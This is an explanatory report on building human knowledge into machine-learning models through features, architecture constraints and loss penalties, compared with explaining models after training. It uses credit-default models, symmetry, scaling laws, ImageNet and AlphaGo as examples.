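# Guiding a model's features and architecture, compared with explaining it after training

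## What it means to guide a model and what it means to explain one

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, which a computer sets during training by comparing the formula's output with past examples. People can bring their own understanding to the model by guiding it, which means choosing what goes into it, what form it may take or what its training penalises. Or they can train it without restrictions and explain it afterwards. Researchers disagree about when to use each approach. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, urged people to build readable models for decisions that seriously affect someone's life. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, saw a use for readable models where the underlying relationship is fairly simple, and for explanation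 afterwards where only an intricate model predicts well enough.

Lending is a good place to see the difference, because lenders already do most of what the two camps recommend.

### Fitting and testing a model of loan default

Suppose a lender holds records of several hundred thousand past loans. Each record gives the borrower's income, debt and number of late payments, and whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. The lender wants a formula that turns a new applicant's record into a probability of default. The quantities that enter the formula are its features. A simple formula adds them up with weights:

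$$s = b + w_1 \cdot \text{income} + w_2 \cdot \text{debt} + w_3 \cdot \text{late payments}$$

A second step converts the sum $s$ into a probability between 0 and 1. Training determines the values of the parameters $b$, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. The architecture is the fixed formula that uses them, here a weighted sum followed by the conversion to a probability. A neural network has a different architecture, with many layers of such sums, and can represent far more functions.

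Training needs a measure of how bad the current predictions are, called the training loss. A common choice is to take, for each loan, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If a borrower defaulted, the loss for that loan is about 0.1 if the model had put the risk of default at 90%, and about 2.3 if it had put the risk at 10%. The computer starts from arbitrary parameters, calculates the loss over all the records, shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

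A low loss on the loans used for training is weak evidence that a model will judge new applicants well, because a flexible enough model can reproduce the outcome of every recorded loan, including outcomes due to chance. So the lender sets some loans aside before training and measures accuracy on those. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared credit models on five public datasets and held back a random 30% of the records in four of them. The fifth dataset came from Lending Club, a marketplace for loans between individuals, and was split by date, with 829,347 loans from 2007 to 2015 for training and 225,277 loans from 2017 and 2018 for testing. Splitting by date is closer to how a lender uses a model, since a model trained today must judge later applicants, whose incomes, debts and economic conditions may differ from those of earlier borrowers. Such a difference between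 the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift.

The lender might also train on ten thousand, a hundred thousand and a million loans, and fit a curve to the test errors. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how error falls as data, parameters or computation grow. Scaling laws matter for guidance because a hint that helps a model trained on ten thousand loans may not help one trained on a million.

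### Why the data never settle the matter

If no past borrower owed more than three times their income, two models could make the same predictions for every recorded loan but opposite predictions for an applicant who owes five times her income, and the records would not show which was right. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. The review *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces the idea to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who argued in 1980 that agreement with the training examples is never enough to pick out one generalisation. The review also notes that at least one of all the rules that fit the old data gets every new case wrong, so a method with an inductive bias will not necessarily do better than one that makes no prediction.

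*The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives a simple example of guiding a model badly. If the true relationship is $y = x^2$ but the model can only fit straight lines, its predictions will stay wrong however much data it gets.

Every model has some inductive bias, including those people call unrestricted. In a large neural network, this bias comes from the architecture, the loss and the optimizer, and researchers do not fully understand their effects. Guiding a model means trying to choose part of its bias on purpose.

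### Three points at which people can guide a model

*Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) surveys ways to put human knowledge into learning systems and sorts them by where in the process the knowledge enters. It identifies three points before or during training where knowledge can enter, and the lender can use each of them.

One way to guide a model is to choose its features. Loan officers know that a debt of 20,000 is harder to repay on an income of 30,000 than on one of 100,000, so a lender adds the ratio of debt to income as a feature. A weighted sum of debt and income cannot reproduce that ratio. If the weights give the same score to everyone with a ratio of one half, they will give different scores to two people who have a ratio of one quarter but different incomes. Once the ratio is a feature, the weighted sum can include it directly.

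At the level of architecture, the lender can require that predicted risk never falls as debt rises, with everything else in the application equal. Modellers call this a monotonicity constraint. In a neural network, one old method is to forbid negative weights on every path from debt to the output. Credit modellers more often use gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each one fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. A tree sorts borrowers with questions such as whether debt exceeds 20,000. The software refuses any split that would give the more indebted group the lower risk, and it bounds the values further down the tree so that later splits cannot undo the order. According to *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026), boosting with such constraints has become the de facto standard in credit modelling. (If the debt-to-income ratio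 is a feature too, the lender has to constrain both columns, since extra debt moves both.)

The training loss is the remaining opening. Say the lender may not weigh marital status. It could delete the column, which is guidance through features. It could also keep the column and penalise its use: for each applicant, compute the predicted risk once with the recorded status and once with the status switched, and add the difference to the loss. Von Rueden and colleagues write the general recipe as a search for the function $f$ that minimises

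$$\lambda_l \sum_i L(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda_r R(f) + \lambda_k L_k(f(x_i), x_i)$$

$x_i$ holds the features of loan $i$, and $y_i$ is its outcome. The first term is the ordinary loss, the second is a general preference for simpler functions, and the third measures how far the model departs from the intended rule. The three $\lambda$s set the weight of each term. The third term does not use $y_i$, so the lender can also apply the penalty to applicants it turned away, whose loans have no outcomes. Deleting the marital status column is simpler for a table of loans, but a penalty is more useful where nobody can remove the unwanted evidence, as with the background of a photograph. With either method, the other columns can still reveal marital status.

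The same piece of knowledge can often be added to a model at more than one point. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, also wanted credit scores that move in the right direction, and trained their network with a penalty for violations. The penalty discourages violations, whereas the restriction on splits makes them impossible.

Von Rueden and colleagues also list the use of knowledge to check a finished model, where people discard or flag predictions that contradict known facts. This check filters the model's predictions without changing the model, so it is not guidance in the sense used here.

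### Guiding for accuracy and guiding for readability

People guide models to improve predictions on new cases or to build models that people can follow. A choice that helps with one purpose may not help with the other.

An interpretable model is one restricted so that people can see how it reaches a prediction by inspecting it. The weighted sum above is interpretable if it has few features, because a loan officer can do the arithmetic and see that late payments led to the rejection. A black-box model is one whose computation people cannot follow by inspecting it. Rudin also counts a model as a black box when its owner keeps the formula secret, but secrecy is a separate problem, which disclosing the formula would solve.

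The debt rule shows that guiding a model can do little to explain it. A boosted model may contain hundreds of trees. With the constraint in place, a bank supervisor can be sure that more debt never lowers any applicant's predicted risk, but still nobody can trace a particular refusal through the trees by eye. Koklev describes such constraints as a way to deliver interpretability. Rudin is more guarded and places models whose only constraint is that predictions rise with one variable at the "lightly constrained" end of a spectrum, with fully transparent models at the other end. Rudin's description fits better, because the constraint makes one aspect of the model's behaviour predictable and leaves the rest as hard to read as before.

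Its effect on accuracy is a separate measurement. Koklev trained each model with and without the constraints and compared the two versions by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. The "price" is the relative loss:

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{free}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{constrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{free}}} \times 100\%$$

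On the Lending Club loans, with three of eight features constrained, the loss in performance averaged 0.1% across three software libraries. On a dataset of Polish company bankruptcies, with 41 of 64 features constrained, it averaged 2.4%. The Polish training set was less than a hundredth of the size, so the larger loss could come from having more constraints, less data, or both.

Symmetry provides a clearer example. Unlike a table of loans, a microscope image of tissue can be rotated, and a tumour is still a tumour at any angle. Engineers can build this fact into a network's architecture so that rotating the image rotates the network's internal maps in the corresponding way, a property called equivariance. If the output is a single label, it stays the same. This is strong guidance, and its purpose is accuracy. It does not make the network easier to understand, because the network still has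 a vast number of parameters with no evident meaning.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, worked with networks of this type, though the symmetries were shifts of a signal and reorderings of a graph's nodes. They treated the networks as opaque and applied explanation methods from outside. The resulting explanations could fail to reflect the symmetry. In one example with pictures of clothing, the network gave an image and its transformed version exactly the same probability of being a T-shirt, but the map of pixels marked as important changed when it should not have.

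People may also restrict a model solely to make it readable. A lender might limit its model to five questions with whole-number points so that a clerk can add up the score at the counter. The lender wouldn't expect this to improve predictions, though on some data the model may be only slightly less accurate.

### Explaining a refusal afterwards

Now suppose the lender trains the model with no ratio, rule or penalty. The model estimates one applicant's risk at 38%, and the lender refuses her. If she asks why, an analyst can replace her debt with a typical figure and run the model again, do the same separately for her income and her late payments, and report which change lowered the estimated risk most. This is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's behaviour that people produce after training without changing the model. More elaborate attribution methods take a similar approach, dividing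 a prediction among its inputs.

An explanation made after training may be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An explanation can also be unfaithful even if it reproduces the model's outputs correctly. Suppose the lender's model uses income and debt but not postcodes, and poorer applicants cluster in certain districts. A second, simpler model based on postcodes could reproduce most of the refusals, but telling an applicant "you were refused because of where you live" would misdescribe the first model's computation. Rudin makes this argument about models that predict reoffending, where an imitation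 built on race could match a model that uses only age and criminal record.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They also want to apply the same tests to models labeled "inherently interpretable", because they consider the label only a claim until someone has tested it.

A post-hoc explanation does not change a model's predictions. In Murdoch and colleagues' framework, restricting a model can change its accuracy on new data, but analysing a trained model cannot. The refused applicant learns something about her 38%, but the figure stays the same. In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which someone with a good credit history is placed in the high-risk group, and the explanation gives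 the high credit score as the reason. The people in charge of the model can now see the fault, but the explanation does not include instructions for removing it.

Removing a fault from a model usually takes some form of guidance. *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (2020) gives a small example using Taiwanese credit-card records. The experimenters trained a model on two features, marital status and the April repayment record, and wanted to ensure that it would not penalise people for paying early. They retrained it with a constraint that ruled this out, and the new model satisfied the constraint with only a tiny change in accuracy on the test data. A plot of the model's predictions is enough to check for such a fault when there are two features, but with two hundred, an analyst would probably need a post-hoc method to find it before anyone could write the constraint.

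### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

Authors do not agree on what "interpretable" and "explainable" mean. Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026) collected definitions from the literature in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*. Some of the authors they quote treat the words as synonyms, while others strictly distinguish them. One group uses "ante-hoc explainability" for what Rudin would call interpretability. Jacovi and Goldberg use the terms interchangeably. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) reserves "interpretable" for models that are not black boxes and "explainable" for methods applied after training.

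The rest of this report stays close to that last usage. "Interpretable" describes a model that people can read directly, and a "post-hoc explanation" is an account, produced after training, of any other model. "Explainable" appears only where a source's own wording requires it. A monotone boosted model therefore counts as guided but not as interpretable, although it would qualify under Rudin's broader definition, which includes any model that obeys known structure in its domain.

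## Why built-in knowledge can raise or lower accuracy

Restricting a model leaves fewer parameters to estimate, so chance patterns in the training data distort it less. This reduces variance, the error due to limited data. But the restricted form may be unable to match the true relationship, which causes an error called bias that more data will not fix. "Bias" has a narrower meaning here than in "inductive bias", which covers any preference among solutions. Guidance helps when it reduces the error from variance by more than it increases the error from bias, and this can change as the amount of training data grows.

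### Least squares with fixed inputs

Suppose the lender wants to predict an amount, such as the money it will lose on each loan. Least-squares regression chooses the weights that minimise the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded amounts. With $n$ loans and $d$ weights, assume that each recorded amount is

$$y_i = \theta_1 x_{i1} + \dots + \theta_d x_{id} + \varepsilon_i$$

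where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero, has variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent from loan to loan. Assume also that the inputs are fixed, meaning that the lender will predict new outcomes for borrowers with the same features as those in the training set. Even someone who knew the true weights would have an average squared error of $\sigma^2$. The excess error is whatever a fitted model adds to that.

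Bach (2020), in *Learning theory from first principles*, shows that the expected excess error of least squares is exactly $\sigma^2 d/n$. The $n$ recorded amounts can be treated as one point in $n$-dimensional space. The predictions that $d$ weights can produce form a flat $d$-dimensional region, and least squares picks the point in that region closest to the recorded amounts. The noise has an expected squared size of $\sigma^2$ in each of the $n$ directions. The fit keeps the noise in the region's $d$ directions and removes the rest, so its expected total squared error is $\sigma^2 d$, or $\sigma^2 d/n$ per loan.

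The absorbed noise lowers the model's error on the data it was fitted to. The expected training error is $\sigma^2(1 - d/n)$, while the expected error on new outcomes is $\sigma^2(1 + d/n)$. Bach illustrates this by fitting a polynomial with six coefficients to points scattered around a curve that needs only three. In his plots, the training error with 10 points was 0.02 and the test error was 0.23. With 316 points, both were 0.06.

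Now suppose that the form cannot represent the truth, and let $b^2$ be the average squared gap between the truth and the best predictions the form allows. With fixed inputs, according to *Random design analysis of ridge regression* (2011), this gap does not affect how far the fitted model is expected to fall short of the best one of its form. The two errors therefore add up:

$$\text{excess error} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + b^2$$

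This example compares two models when the noise variance is 1. The unguided model has 100 parameters and can represent the true relationship. The guided model has 10 parameters, and its form gives it a squared bias of 0.05. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the guidance were exactly right.

| Samples | Unguided, 100 parameters | Guided, 10 parameters, squared bias 0.05 | Guided, 10 parameters, no bias |
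|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 1,800 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.051 | 0.001 |

With 200 samples, the slightly wrong guided model has a fifth of the unguided model's excess error. With 1,800 samples, the two models have equal excess error, and with 10,000, the guided model has five times as much. Almost all of its remaining error is bias, which more data cannot reduce.

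Setting the two errors equal gives the sample size at which the lead changes hands:

$$n^* = \frac{\sigma^2 (d_{\text{unguided}} - d_{\text{guided}})}{b^2}$$

If the noise variance were 4 instead of 1, the guided model would remain the more accurate one up to 7,200 samples. Imperfect guidance therefore stays useful at larger sample sizes when outcomes are noisy, as in lending, where illness or job loss can cause a borrower who looked safe to default.

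If the guidance is exactly right, the guided model's excess error is a tenth of the unguided model's at every sample size, but the absolute gap shrinks from 0.45 to 0.05 to 0.009 as the sample grows. The noise also makes the later gaps hard to notice. At 10,000 samples, the total error is 1.010 for the unguided model and 1.001 for the correctly guided one.

New applicants' features differ from those of old ones, and accounting for this increases the advantage of guidance when data are scarce. If the inputs are random draws from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and the model's form is correct, the expected excess error is $\sigma^2 d/(n-d-1)$, a known result restated in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026). With 200 samples, the unguided model's excess error rises from 0.50 to 1.01, while the correctly guided model's rises only from 0.050 to 0.053. With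 10,000 samples, the correction is negligible. According to *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019), $\sigma^2 d/n$ is also close to the best rate any method can guarantee when there are few parameters relative to samples, under some conditions on the inputs and noise.

This arithmetic applies to the credit models in the previous section, where monotonicity constraints reduced accuracy more on the small Polish dataset than on the large Lending Club one. A correct restriction should help most when data are short, so a shortage of data alone does not explain the larger loss well. Perhaps some of the constraints were false for the Polish companies, or the constraints made the boosting software fit the trees less well.

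### No free lunch

People often justify building knowledge into models by citing the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert first published in the 1990s. The theorems state that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely (Wolpert, 2020, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*).

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone has tasted six kinds and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possible answers for the untasted pair, and any prediction is entirely right under one, half right under two and entirely wrong under one. If the four answers are equally likely, every prediction method has an expected error of one half,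 including one that always predicts the opposite of what the first six bowls suggest.

The result depends on giving the four answers equal weight, which amounts to assuming that the tasted bowls carry no information about the untasted ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore regard the uniform average as an assumption that learning is impossible. Wolpert uses the uniform average as a mathematical tool and does not claim that real problems are uniformly distributed. But he argues that the world's not being uniform does not by itself justify any particular algorithm, since its regularities might suit a different one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that it is up to Wolpert to justify averaging uniformly.

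This dispute matters little for guidance, because both sides accept that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it suits the problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker claim that does not rely on a uniform average over problems: for any algorithm that uses only data, there is some problem on which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Some bias is therefore unavoidable, but this does not mean that people must supply it afresh for each problem, or that all methods are equally good on the problems people actually have.

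Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that a flexible model with a general bias towards simple solutions can work across many subjects and sample sizes. Almost all datasets drawn uniformly at random are incompressible, whereas real datasets have regularities that allow a much shorter description. Neural networks also tend towards functions with short descriptions. In one experiment, the researchers rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the networks still learned well enough for the researchers to prove bounds on their test error.

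In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found limits to this generality. They took the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and replaced some of its fixed mathematical functions with curves fitted to a single task. They then froze the curves and trained new models with them from scratch. On tasks such as four-digit addition, the tailored architectures learned two to three times faster than the standard one. Many of them did worse than the standard transformer when trained on a different algorithmic task. On ordinary text and computer code, the gains were small but carried over better between datasets.

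The experiment is good evidence that a better bias exists for some narrow tasks. It is weaker evidence that guidance by people helps, because an optimisation procedure found the curves using held-out data.

### Averaging over a symmetry

Symmetry is a kind of knowledge that people can often state exactly, and its benefit is easier to calculate. A group is a set of transformations in which every transformation can be undone and any two in succession amount to another member of the set. The four quarter-turns of an image form a group. To make any model $f$ respect a finite group $G$, apply it to every transformed copy of the input and average the results:

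$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} f(gx)$$

where $|G|$ is the number of transformations. Rotating the input only changes the order of the terms, so the average stays the same. For example, suppose a model computes $3a + b$ from two measurements whose order should not matter. Swapping them gives $3b + a$, and the average is $2a + 2b$. Averaging has removed $a - b$, the part of the model that depended on the order.

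Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) prove in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* that if the true function has the symmetry, and transformed inputs are as common as the originals, then averaging lowers the expected squared test error by exactly the average squared size of the removed part. That part could only have added error. If the true function lacks the symmetry, averaging can also remove part of the true pattern. For example, a model that averaged over half-turns could not distinguish a 6 from a 9, and the resulting error would count as bias in the earlier formula.

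They then calculate the gain for least squares. Their theorem assumes that the true relationship is linear and has the symmetry, that the inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, that the noise is independent of the inputs, and that the transformations preserve lengths. If $n > d + 1$, averaging the fitted model reduces its expected error by

$$\frac{\sigma^2 \dim A}{n - d - 1}$$

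Here $\dim A$ is the number of independent directions in the weights that the symmetry rules out. If a linear model has 100 inputs whose order does not matter, it must give them all the same weight, so the symmetry rules out 99 of the 100 directions. With 200 samples and a noise variance of 1, averaging cuts the excess error from 1.01 to 0.01. Without the symmetry, the model would need about 10,000 samples to do as well. If instead the only symmetry is that flipping one input's sign changes nothing, just that input's weight is removed, and the excess error falls by 0.01.

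Using the symmetry before fitting lowers the error further. Replacing the 100 inputs with their sum and fitting a single weight would give an excess error of about 0.005, half that of the model averaged after fitting.

### Guidance that changes the constant or the exponent

How these gains behave as the data grow depends on the scaling law, which in its simplest form is

$$\text{error} = A D^{-\beta}$$

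where $D$ is the amount of data, $A$ is a constant and $\beta$ is the exponent, which sets how fast the error falls. In the least-squares example, the unguided model has $A = 100$, the correctly guided one has $A = 10$, and both have $\beta = 1$. When two models share an exponent, $D^{-\beta}$ cancels from the ratio of their errors. The ratio is then $A_{\text{unguided}}/A_{\text{guided}}$ at every scale, which is why it stayed at ten in the table.

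If guidance raises the exponent, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{A_{\text{unguided}}}{A_{\text{guided}}} \, D^{\,\beta_{\text{guided}} - \beta_{\text{unguided}}}$$

and grows with $D$. Suppose the constants are equal and guidance raises $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.6. The unguided model's error is then about 2 times the guided model's at a thousand examples, 4 times at a million and 8 times at a billion. Wrong guidance adds a floor to the error that does not shrink with $D$, so an unguided model without such a floor will eventually overtake it even if the guided model has the better exponent.

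A smaller constant can still greatly reduce the amount of data a model needs. An unguided model needs $2^{1/\beta}$ times as many examples to match a guided model whose constant is half as large. That is 4 times as many if $\beta$ is 0.5, but about 1,000 times as many if $\beta$ is 0.1. The multiple is the same at every scale, but the extra examples may be harder to find at larger scales. A lender with 1,000 loans might find 4,000, but one with 10 million might not find 40 million.

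Symmetry can change either quantity, as Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, show for a more flexible method than a weighted sum. Kernel regression predicts from the training examples most similar to a new case, with a penalty on functions that vary too sharply. They assume that the true function has the symmetry exactly and a known degree of smoothness $s$, and that the inputs are spread over a smooth, bounded space. The excess error then falls in proportion to

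$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2 V}{n}\right)^{s/(s + d/2)}$$

In this formula, $d$ and $V$ are the dimension and volume of the space formed by treating all transformed versions of an input as one point. No method can improve on this rate for the hardest functions of that smoothness.

A finite group of transformations divides the volume by the number of transformations without changing the dimension. The model behaves as if it had that many times more samples, which changes only the constant. For square images with $m$ pixels on each side, building in all the shifts multiplies the effective sample size by $m^2$. However, the gain can be smaller when there are few samples, and it approaches the size of the group only as the samples become numerous (*On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, 2021).

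Continuous symmetries, such as rotation by any angle, can lower the dimension and so change the exponent. Tahmasebi and Jegelka consider sets of $m$ points in three-dimensional space, where moving and rotating the whole set changes nothing. The dimension falls from $3m$ to $3m - 6$. With four points, it halves from 12 to 6, and for a smoothness of 8 the exponent rises from 0.57 to 0.73. With 100 points, it falls only from 300 to 294, and for a smoothness of 200 the exponent rises only from 0.57 to 0.58. The effect of an exact continuous symmetry on the exponent therefore depends on how much of the problem's variation the symmetry accounts for.

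In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) measured different scaling exponents for different architectures on molecules. This conflicts with what they describe as a common assumption among researchers, that the choice among capable architectures changes only the constant in the scaling law. That assumption supports the argument for relying on scale rather than built-in knowledge.

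### Why counting parameters is not enough

In the least-squares example, each additional parameter lets the model fit more noise. This reasoning fails for models with more parameters than training examples, including many neural networks. Such a model can fit the training data exactly in infinitely many ways, so its error on new data depends on which solution the training method finds. In linear regression, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest weights if it starts from zero.

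Elesedy and Zaidi's formulas also cover models with more parameters than samples. With 200 samples and a noise variance of 1, noise contributes 1.01 to the error of a model with 100 parameters. This contribution grows without limit as the number of parameters approaches 200, then falls again. At 1,000 parameters it is only 0.25, whereas the formula $\sigma^2 d/n$ would give 5. The larger model also has another source of error, because 200 samples cannot determine all 1,000 of its true weights, but the total error no longer rises steadily with the number of parameters, a pattern researchers call double descent.

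Penalising large weights also weakens the link between a model's number of parameters and its error. Bach analyses ridge regression, which adds such a penalty to least squares, and derives a bound on the excess error that depends on the noise and the sizes of the true weights and inputs, but does not contain the number of parameters. The bound shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of samples.

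For neural networks, Goldblum and colleagues use a bound based on how far someone can compress the trained model. With probability $1 - \delta$, the test error exceeds the training error by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the model. If a network with a million parameters compresses to 10,000 bits and trained on 100,000 examples, the bound is about 19 percentage points at 95% confidence. That is loose, but a bound based on a million separately stored parameters would be useless.

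Removing parameters from a large network may reduce the data it needs by much less than the number of parameters removed suggests, because training may already favour solutions close to the restricted form. Elesedy and Zaidi raise the possibility that, on many problems, ordinary training might find an approximately symmetric solution whatever the architecture, so building in the symmetry would add little. Their theorem rules this out for linear least squares with noisy data, but not for neural networks, so researchers have to train networks with and without the built-in symmetry and compare them.

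## Hand-designed features against learned features

Nobody can tell from one pixel whether a photograph shows a dog, or from one sample of a sound recording which word someone spoke. For decades, engineers therefore wrote fixed procedures that turned pixels or samples into more useful features, then trained a fairly simple model on those features. A deep network learns the features along with the rest of the model. Learned features have largely replaced designed ones for images and, to a lesser extent, for speech. Designed features have lasted longest for tables of records like the lender's.

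### A recipe for pictures and a recipe for speech

In 2005 Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published the histogram of oriented gradients, a set of features for finding pedestrians in photographs. For each pixel, a program subtracts the brightness of the pixel on its left from that of the pixel on its right, and does the same vertically. The two differences, $g_x$ and $g_y$, give the strength and direction of the change in brightness at that point:

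$$\text{strength} = \sqrt{g_x^2 + g_y^2}, \qquad \text{angle} = \arctan(g_y/g_x)$$

The strength is large at edges. The program divides the image into 8-by-8-pixel squares, sorts the strengths in each square into nine bins by angle, and adds up each bin. It then groups neighbouring squares into overlapping blocks of four and rescales the 36 numbers in each block to a standard overall size. An image of 64 by 128 pixels has 105 blocks and therefore 3,780 features.

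Each step reflects an assumption about photographs. Outlines matter more than absolute brightness, so the program keeps only differences in brightness. A person shifted two pixels to the left is still a person, so the program records which edges a square contains but not their exact positions. It also rescales the blocks to remove the effect of a shadow that dims part of the scene.

For speech, the usual features were mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. A program cuts the recording into frames of about 25 milliseconds, one every 10 milliseconds, and measures how much energy each frame has at each frequency. It adds up the energy in a few dozen overlapping bands, spaced evenly on the mel scale, which approximates how listeners judge pitch:

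$$m = 2595 \, \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right)$$

The range from 0 to 1,000 hertz covers 1,000 mels, but the range from 7,000 to 8,000 hertz covers only about 138, so the bands are narrow for low sounds and wide for high ones. The program takes the logarithm of each band's energy $E_j$ and combines the $M$ bands with cosine waves:

$$c_k = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log E_j \, \cos\left(\frac{\pi k (j - \tfrac{1}{2})}{M}\right)$$

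The coefficients with small $k$ describe the broad shape of the spectrum, which depends on the position of the tongue and lips. Those with large $k$ describe finer ripples, which come largely from the pitch of the voice. Engineers typically kept only the first 13 or so coefficients, so a second of speech shrank from 16,000 samples to about 1,300 numbers. This works well for English, but in Mandarin pitch distinguishes words, so engineers often had to add it back as a separate feature.

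A convolutional network is structured much like the recipe for pictures. Its first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1, for example, subtracts the left neighbour from the right one. The network then typically sets negative sums to zero, merges neighbouring results, and passes them to another layer that does the same. Unlike in the recipe, training sets the weights in every layer to lower the loss on the final task. According to *Optimal Approach for Image Recognition using Deep Convolutional Architecture* (2019), the lower layers extract basic features such as edges, and higher layers combine them into shapes. The drawback is that most numbers inside a deep network have no definite meaning, unlike the 3,780 histogram numbers.

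Learned features have replaced hand-designed ones less completely in speech. Some networks take the raw waveform as input, but OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, takes the logarithms of the mel energies and leaves out only the final cosine step.

### ImageNet in 2012

In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. A program's top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five of its guesses were wrong. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the second-best entry, according to *ZynqNet* (2020). *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, describes the winner as a network trained directly on colour values. The runner-up used linear classifiers with Fisher vectors,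 which summarise many local image descriptions in one long list of numbers. In 2013 the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks.

The two entries differed in more than their features. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and used a new technique, dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. *Advancements in Image Classification using Convolutional Neural Network* (2019) reports that it trained on two graphics processors for five to six days, with a type of unit that made training faster. The 15.3% error also came from averaging seven networks, two of which had trained on extra ImageNet pictures. A single network had an error of about 18%, still far below the runner-up's.

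The same review describes AlexNet's architecture as a much larger version of the one in LeNet-5, a network from the 1990s. Learned features had therefore been available for years before they won the contest. More labelled pictures, faster processors and the improvements in training probably made the difference, but the contest does not show how much each contributed.

### AlphaGo with and without human games

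DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its networks had first learned to imitate moves from human games, and their input included hand-designed features, such as how many free points surround a group of stones. In 2017, DeepMind's *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned only from games against itself. Its input was just the positions of the stones over recent moves and whose turn it was. After three days and about 4.9 million games, a count given in *The FIL Hypothesis* (Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee.

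AlphaGo Zero also had a new architecture. It used a newer type of network with shortcuts between layers, and a single network instead of two to suggest moves and judge positions. DeepMind tested these changes separately on a fixed set of games and found that each added roughly 600 Elo points. A 600-point lead means winning about 97% of games, so the new architecture alone might have been enough to win the match by a wide margin.

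Two other comparisons better isolate the effect of human knowledge. AlphaGo Master had much the same architecture and training method as AlphaGo Zero, but it began with human games and used hand-designed features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 games to 11. DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture purely to imitate human experts. It predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network beat it after only a day of training. Human games were a poor substitute for self-play, although this experiment didn't test whether they would have been a useful starting point for it.

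DeepMind still supplied the rules of Go, a network suited to a grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board does not change the game.

### Sutton's argument

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) draws a general conclusion from such cases. He starts from the falling cost of computation. During a typical research project, the available computing power barely changes, so adding knowledge of the subject is one of the few ways to get better results. Over a slightly longer period, computing power grows enormously. Sutton argues that researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems, and that this always helps in the short term but in the long run stops helping and even holds back progress. The breakthrough, he says, eventually comes from methods that use more computation, through search and learning.

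Sutton's claim that building in knowledge always helps at first is too strong. The monotonicity constraints on credit models described earlier lowered accuracy as soon as Koklev added them. Sutton's argument would work just as well if built-in knowledge usually helped at first.

The claimed plateau is plausible because a fixed recipe for computing features discards information that no later stage can recover, so more data or computation cannot lower the error below some floor. ImageNet results fit this pattern briefly. The 2011 winner used designed features and had an error of about 26%, as did the best entry of that kind in 2012, but one year is too short to establish a plateau. Sutton also argues that encoding knowledge takes researchers' time away from scaling and complicates methods in ways that make them harder to scale.

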